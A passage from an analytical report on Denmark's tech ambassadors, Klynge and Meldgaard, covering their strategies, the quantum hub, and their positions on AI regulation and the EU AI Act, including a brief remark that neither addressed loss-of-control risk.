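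The office contributed to the Danish government's white paper *Towards a better social contract with big tech*. The office's *KPI 1* describes nine principles for relations between democracies and large technology companies, covering democratic oversight, children's safety and support for democratic debate. The white paper states the government's position and does not bind companies. Under a separate agreement on media policy in 2022, the government formally asked the leading platforms in Denmark for more transparency and better access for researchers. The office reports this request but not the platforms' replies. The next government continued work on the subject by appointing its own expert group on the tech giants.

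### The 2024 strategy and the quantum hub

Meldgaard told parliament's digitalisation committee in February 2024 that a new strategy was coming. Her opening remarks, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's *Tech ambassadørens indledende bemærkninger til det tekniske møde med Folketingets Digitaliseringsudvalg* (2024), listed four things as results: the EU's digital diplomacy, NATO's greater attention to technology, Tech for Democracy, and the exchange of information with companies about cyber threats. She did not mention the 21 indicators, and none of the results she listed was a change in a company's conduct.

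The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark (2024) dated the new strategy May 2024. It has four priorities:

- **Geopolitical engagement with the tech industry**, which includes promoting Europe as a technological leader and Danish technology abroad.
- **Responsible governance for new and critical technologies**, chiefly AI and quantum technology.
- **Security policy cooperation on technology**, through NATO, the EU and the cyber security industry.
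- **Global norms and partnerships**, from digital rights at the UN to closer work with countries such as Brazil, India and Kenya.

The ministry still wanted companies to take more responsibility, but it now gave much more weight to competition between the United States and China and to Europe's industry. It supported cutting burdens and costs for companies in Europe, and it brought exports and investment firmly into the strategy, although DIIS had asked for less focus on them.

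Quantum technology uses the behaviour of very small particles to calculate, measure and communicate in ways that ordinary devices can't. It matters to Denmark for both commercial and security reasons, because the country is strong in the research and a future quantum computer might break the encryption that now protects data. The government set up an International Quantum Hub in the foreign ministry under its national quantum strategy. According to IDSF, Bjerregaard helped to establish the hub as deputy ambassador. Its job is to arrange cooperation with other leading quantum countries, work on security questions in the EU and NATO, and attract companies to Denmark. It was also to recruit a technical specialist. Denmark already had a 2022 quantum agreement with the United States, and it hosts quantum work under DIANA, NATO's accelerator programme for new technology.

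Neither the 2024 strategy nor the ministry's summary of its *Current priorities* has numbered indicators, and the ministry has not said why it dropped them. As of April 2026, the office's *Impact* page had headings for the results of 2021 to 2023 and for the quantum hub, but none for results under the new strategy. The office may have reported some of this work elsewhere, or only within government.

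A member of parliament could still check on the office using the strategy's more specific promises. The ministry said it would bring leading European technology companies together in a forum, recruit an AI specialist, hold cyber dialogues with Britain, Ukraine and the United States, and offer officials from partner countries short fellowships in Silicon Valley. Most of these are activities too, but it would be easy to find out whether they happened.

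## What the ambassadors said and did about AI governance

AI governance means the laws, standards, agreements and company practices that direct how people build and use AI. Klynge rarely treated it as a separate subject and usually mentioned AI alongside jobs, privacy and the power of large companies. He left office before the EU proposed an AI law and nearly three years before ChatGPT came out. Meldgaard was in office when generative AI, which produces text and images on request, reached the public.

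### Klynge as ambassador

When Klynge started in 2017, he told GovInsider that the critical discussion with the companies would be about data protection. By May 2018 he was also discussing AI's effect on work. He told The Washington Diplomat that technology could massively disrupt the labour market and that many people would need retraining, but that Denmark expected a lot of new jobs on balance, though nobody really knew. The prime minister had set up a Disruption Council, with public and private members, to consider which jobs AI would remove and which it would create. Klynge was most hopeful about health care, where he expected machine learning to improve prevention, diagnosis and surgery.

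In an interview with The National the same month, he listed AI, biotechnology and gene modification as "existential issues for countries". He seems to have meant that they would affect countries' prosperity and influence, since he had just said that technology would decide the winners and losers of the next decade. He also thought that technology changed too fast for governments to regulate and that the industry could not regulate itself, so the two would have to work together. He was too pessimistic about governments, since GDPR took effect that month and the EU passed a law on AI within six years.

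Klynge's clearest remarks on AI rules came in October 2019, when VentureBeat asked him about Amazon's and Google's public proposals for how governments should regulate them. He welcomed the proposals but said it was not yet clear whether some of them were window dressing. He wanted the companies to be transparent, which he called the fundamental requirement for good regulation. He thought lawmakers should understand enough about how the systems work to write sensible rules, but he did not think the companies had to open their algorithms. He argued that this would help the companies too, because bad regulation hurts them commercially.

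He did not say how lawmakers would get this understanding. A company can explain much about a system and still leave out what matters. Without an audit or a legal duty to disclose, a regulator would be relying on companies' goodwill, which Klynge had often found lacking.

In the same interview, he feared that China might build more advanced AI systems and dominate the world market, because Chinese companies had almost unlimited access to data while Europe protected individuals' data. He also worried about facial recognition and surveillance in China, and about promising European AI start-ups being bought before they could grow. He concluded that Europe and the United States had to work closely together, though he said he was no expert on Europe's AI industry.

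### Klynge at Microsoft

The European Commission published its White Paper on AI, the first outline of an AI law, in February 2020, which was Klynge's last month as ambassador. In June he answered it on behalf of Microsoft. Klynge (2020), in *Trust and Excellence Made in Europe*, praised the Commission's initiative and asked it to:

- encourage companies to adopt standards for trustworthy AI, and if they don't do so voluntarily, oblige them by law, at least for high-risk uses;
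- avoid compliance costs that would keep safer and better products off the market;
- write different rules for risks to safety and risks to fundamental rights;
- make clear which duties fall on developers and which on deployers, the organisations that put AI to use, and give each duty to whoever is best placed to carry it out;
- rely on existing law as far as possible.

This was a company's position, which Klynge signed as its vice president. The requests about costs and existing law are close to the light touch he had described in 2018 as Denmark's preference.

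Microsoft's own interest is clearest in how it wanted to divide duties between AI suppliers and their customers. *A Balancing Act* (2021), its unsigned corporate post on the draft AI Act, gives the example of a restaurant that buys a text-analysis service. Using the service to find praise in customer reviews carries little risk, but using it to select job applicants by their CVs could violate their rights. Microsoft argued that the supplier often can't see how a customer is using the service, so accountability should lie with those closest to the people affected. It accepted that suppliers still had to test their systems and be open about them.

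This has some merit, but a restaurant can't easily test whether the service marks down women's CVs, whereas Microsoft can. The final AI Act places duties on both. It also uses the word "deployer", as Microsoft had asked, though many others also commented on the draft.

At a POLITICO conference in June 2021, Klynge said that most of the coming regulation was "very much aligned" with what Microsoft thought important. Microsoft's summary, *Casper Klynge shares his thoughts on tech regulation in Europe*, adds that regulating high-risk uses is the right approach, provided the rules don't stifle innovation. That month he also signed a call for a transatlantic technology alliance, which Microsoft published on its EU policy blog.

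Klynge's views on the content of AI rules seem to have changed little. Before he joined Microsoft, he already favoured light regulation and cooperation with the United States, and he had taken no position on the AI Act that he could later contradict. The way he spoke about companies changed more. As ambassador he told the Mountain View Voice that his job included "gradually forcing through" a sense of responsibility at their headquarters. He also doubted the motives of some companies that proposed their own rules, though he later wrote such proposals himself at Microsoft. His request for transparency also became narrower, from letting lawmakers understand how systems work to having developers disclose limitations and risks.

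In the abstract of *Europe's (AI) Dilemma*, an undated talk from his later job at the Danish Chamber of Commerce, Klynge raises the concern that AI will make non-European technology even more dominant, and asks whether regulation strikes the right balance. He was again working for an organisation that represents business, although his previous employer was one of those dominant non-European companies.

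### Meldgaard's 2023 interview

Meldgaard gave her fullest account of AI five months after ChatGPT came out, in a podcast interview with Courtney Radsch, a researcher at UCLA's law school. *A Conversation with Denmark's Tech Ambassador* (Hendrix, 2023) contains the transcript.

Engtoft Meldgaard saw the purpose of technology as helping to solve the largest problems, such as those in education, health care and energy. She rejected the idea that technology is neutral, because people build values into it when they design, sell and regulate it. This implies that governments should talk to companies while they are still designing their products. Because good laws take time, she saw diplomacy as a way to tell companies what matters to Denmark until the laws are ready. She also expected companies to do more than the law requires. The weakness of this argument is that a company can agree with all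 of it without changing what it does.

In a more specific request, she asked companies to invest in AI systems that need less personal information, and gave the example of a digital identity that tells a website only whether someone is over 18. Radsch objected that generative AI depends on vast amounts of data scraped from the web, and cited research suggesting that developers have to trade privacy against accuracy. Meldgaard did not answer the objection. She had earlier named Apple as a company that does well by selling privacy, but Apple makes most of its money from devices, so Apple's success doesn't show that a developer of large AI models could do the same.

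#### Regulating AI

Meldgaard wanted to "slow down a little bit". The EU was still negotiating its AI law, and she defended the slow process because it gives 27 governments and civil society a say. In the meantime, she would sort uses of AI by risk, and some would have to wait. A company could start using GPT-4 straight away to save energy in a warehouse. Welfare benefits and legal decisions needed much more care, with explanations for decisions, a human to review them and sometimes several rounds of approval.

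Radsch asked whether there was time for this, mentioning Italy's restrictions on ChatGPT and a public letter, signed by Elon Musk and many others, that called for a moratorium. Meldgaard replied that of course governments could regulate AI, because technology "not yet at least, does not move by itself". She said people decide whether a citizen who calls the municipality talks to an official or a chatbot. She also did not want to make jobs obsolete. She thought machines should take over work that wears out the body, but she wanted to talk to a human being about her medical records or her child's welfare, and she pointed out that millions of young people in poorer countries were looking for work.

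This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can steer technology, but it doesn't address who steers it. A government can keep staff at its own counters, but a bank or a software firm will make its own choice. Sorting AI by use also has a gap, because a warehouse and a court may use the same model. Meldgaard herself said the models were becoming a general-purpose technology, and EU legislators later added separate duties for general-purpose models to the AI Act.

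She said Denmark's digitisation minister was due in Silicon Valley about a month later to tell the developers what Danish politicians expected of generative AI and which risks they wanted addressed.

#### Small languages and journalism

Meldgaard argued that few others would make Danish training data available, so Denmark had set up an online collection of datasets itself. Her office had also pressed the big platforms to support the languages of Greenland and the Faroe Islands, and later reported a change in Google's app store as a result. She worried that platforms would have many English-speaking moderators before an American election but very few who understood Danish. She hoped that AI could generate artificial data for languages with little text, though a model trained on very little Greenlandic is likely to produce poor training data in that language.

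This is probably the best use of an ambassador in the interview, because the request is specific, the market is too small to make companies act on their own, and Denmark knows more about the problem than they do. But when Radsch asked how interested Silicon Valley was in improving Danish resources, Meldgaard did not name an AI developer that had promised anything.

Radsch also asked who should own or be paid for the data that AI systems learn from. Meldgaard said communities that supply data in their languages must be compensated. She preferred open-source software and publicly owned digital infrastructure to a negotiation between a small group and a giant company. She did not address whether anyone can hold copyright in what AI produces.

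She gave journalism as an example of a bad bargain. She estimated that the money platforms paid European news outlets under the new EU copyright rules covered perhaps one journalist per outlet per year. She thought that platforms should not decide which free media they carry, and that social media and the press depend on each other and have to find a solution together. She saw it as an ambassador's role to provide a place for that conversation, and admitted that no country had fully solved the problem.

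### The 2024 strategy and the years after it

A year later Meldgaard put more weight on growth. She told Euronews in 2024, a week after the new strategy came out, that the focus would be on making Europe a "tech superpower". She said the EU had led on regulation, but large companies overseas still shaped the market, and start-ups would keep leaving for the United States as long as Europe was 27 separate markets. Klynge had raised a similar concern in 2019.

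In *A Responsible Technological Future for Denmark and the World* (2024), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark made broad commitments on AI. It said it would promote Danish priorities and values on AI in international forums and in talks with the leading companies, aiming for cooperation on norms, rules and standards. It would also publicise how Denmark uses AI in democracy, climate policy, health and welfare.

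In the EU, the ministry would work for a single European position on global frameworks for AI. In NATO, it would press the alliance to do more to ensure that technologies with both civilian and military applications are developed and used responsibly. At the UN, it would work through the EU for an ambitious Global Digital Compact, an agreement on the internet and new technologies. Meldgaard expected the compact to become the "north star" for tech diplomats. Denmark wanted it to protect human rights, keep civil society and companies involved, and direct AI towards education, health, poverty and climate change.

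Reaching agreement on AI outside Europe was likely to be difficult. The ministry reprinted a 2022 Ipsos survey that asked people whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 78% agreed, in India 71% and in Brazil 57%, against 35% in the United States and 31% in France. Denmark wanted closer partnerships with India and Brazil, among other countries, and their citizens were much less cautious about AI than Europeans were.

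UN members adopted the compact in September 2024, agreeing to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Denmark worked through the EU, so its own contribution is hard to separate. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that Danish tech diplomacy was instrumental in starting NATO's dialogue with the industry, but this claim is about technology in general. The office also welcomed the Trade and Technology Council, which the EU and the United States set up in 2021, and the ministry saw new possibilities for cooperation in it. The results listed in the ministry's 2024 strategy include no AI rule or standard that Denmark proposed and others adopted. The closest equivalent is the 2021 Human Rights Council resolution on new technologies.

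The strategy gave particular priority to Europe's technology industry before and during Denmark's presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2025. The country that holds the presidency chairs most meetings of national ministers, which gives it unusual influence over the timetable, but other member states expect it to seek compromises as well as promote its own position. The strategy does not describe how Meldgaard's office used the presidency.

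In June 2026 she met Guna Pūce, the head of Latvia's AI centre, who was in Copenhagen to learn how Denmark uses AI in public administration, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Latvia (2026). The strategy had promised this kind of exchange. By September she was speaking for Sparrow Quantum. In Computerworld's *Dansk kvante-virksomhed* (2026), she called for more Danish and European investment in quantum technology and warned of foreign takeovers. She had said similar things about European start-ups while in office, but her employer now stood to benefit.

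### Loss of control and catastrophic risk

Some researchers fear that people could lose control of very advanced AI systems, or that such systems could help someone cause a catastrophe. Neither Klynge nor Meldgaard discusses these dangers in the interviews and articles described above. Klynge's "existential issues" were about countries' place in the world. Meldgaard allowed, with "not yet at least", that technology might one day move by itself, but she was arguing that governments can regulate AI now. The letter that Radsch mentioned asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, but Meldgaard did not address that question.

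An earlier text may hint at her attitude. *Artificial Intelligence and you* (Larsen, 2018), which introduces a World Economic Forum podcast episode on AI, begins with the "fevered dreams of Hollywood directors". It appeared five years before the interview, though, and the podcast series was partly about people who were spotting risks early.

In the 2024 strategy, the ministry wrote that it was necessary to address "both the short- and long-term systemic risks" of AI, but it did not explain the phrase. The AI Act also uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's code of practice for those models, finished in 2025, lists loss of control among these risks. The ministry may have had such dangers in mind, and the office may have raised them with companies in private. An ambassador with access to AI developers is well placed to ask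 how those companies would keep control of a more capable system, and it would be useful to know whether either ambassador did.

### What Denmark can do when the EU makes the rules

Jovan Kurbalija, the director of Diplo, told Euronews in 2024 that Denmark "cannot negotiate AI rules with the tech companies" because that is the EU's responsibility. He made an exception for cyber security, which he said the Lisbon Treaty leaves to the member states.

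He is largely right about the law. The AI Act applies directly in every member state, so a Danish ambassador can't offer a company easier terms in Denmark or impose general rules that conflict with it. The companies also deal with Brussels themselves, without needing a Danish go-between. When the EU drew up its voluntary code for general-purpose models, Microsoft signed it, and Brad Smith stressed that the company was willing to cooperate with the EU's AI regulator. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, TechCentral.ie reported.

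Kurbalija's exception is not quite accurate, however. The treaty reserves national security to the member states, and the EU has passed several cyber security laws. The reservation also matters for AI, because the AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Denmark can set its own terms for those systems, alone or with its NATO allies.

He also leaves out how the EU makes its laws. Danish ministers vote on them in the Council, so Denmark does negotiate AI rules, but with other governments and the European Parliament. An ambassador who knows what developers are about to release, and which requirements they would really struggle to meet, can improve Denmark's position in those talks. The ambassador can also look for allies, as Klynge did at a round table in New Delhi in November 2018. According to Brookings India's *Discussion with H.E. Casper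 Klynge, Denmark’s tech ambassador* (2018), the participants thought India and the EU could write common regulations and standards.

This reply is convincing in principle, and the ministry never claimed that its ambassador could make AI law. But the reply would be stronger with an example of something the office learned from an AI developer that changed Denmark's position on the AI Act.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and evaluate the models. These powers provide much of the transparency that Klynge wanted in 2019, and they make the ambassador less important as a source of information about the largest models. Companies will take a question from the Commission more seriously than one from Denmark, which has no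 say over the fines.

Denmark's tech ambassador still has work that the European Commission is unlikely to do for the country. The AI Act does not require a chatbot to write good Danish or Greenlandic. A Danish authority with an urgent problem may need an answer the same day, while a Commission investigation could take many months. The ambassador's office can pass what it hears to Denmark's representative on the European AI Board, through which the member states advise the Commission. It can also work with governments outside the EU, where the Commission's fines don't determine what the rules should be.
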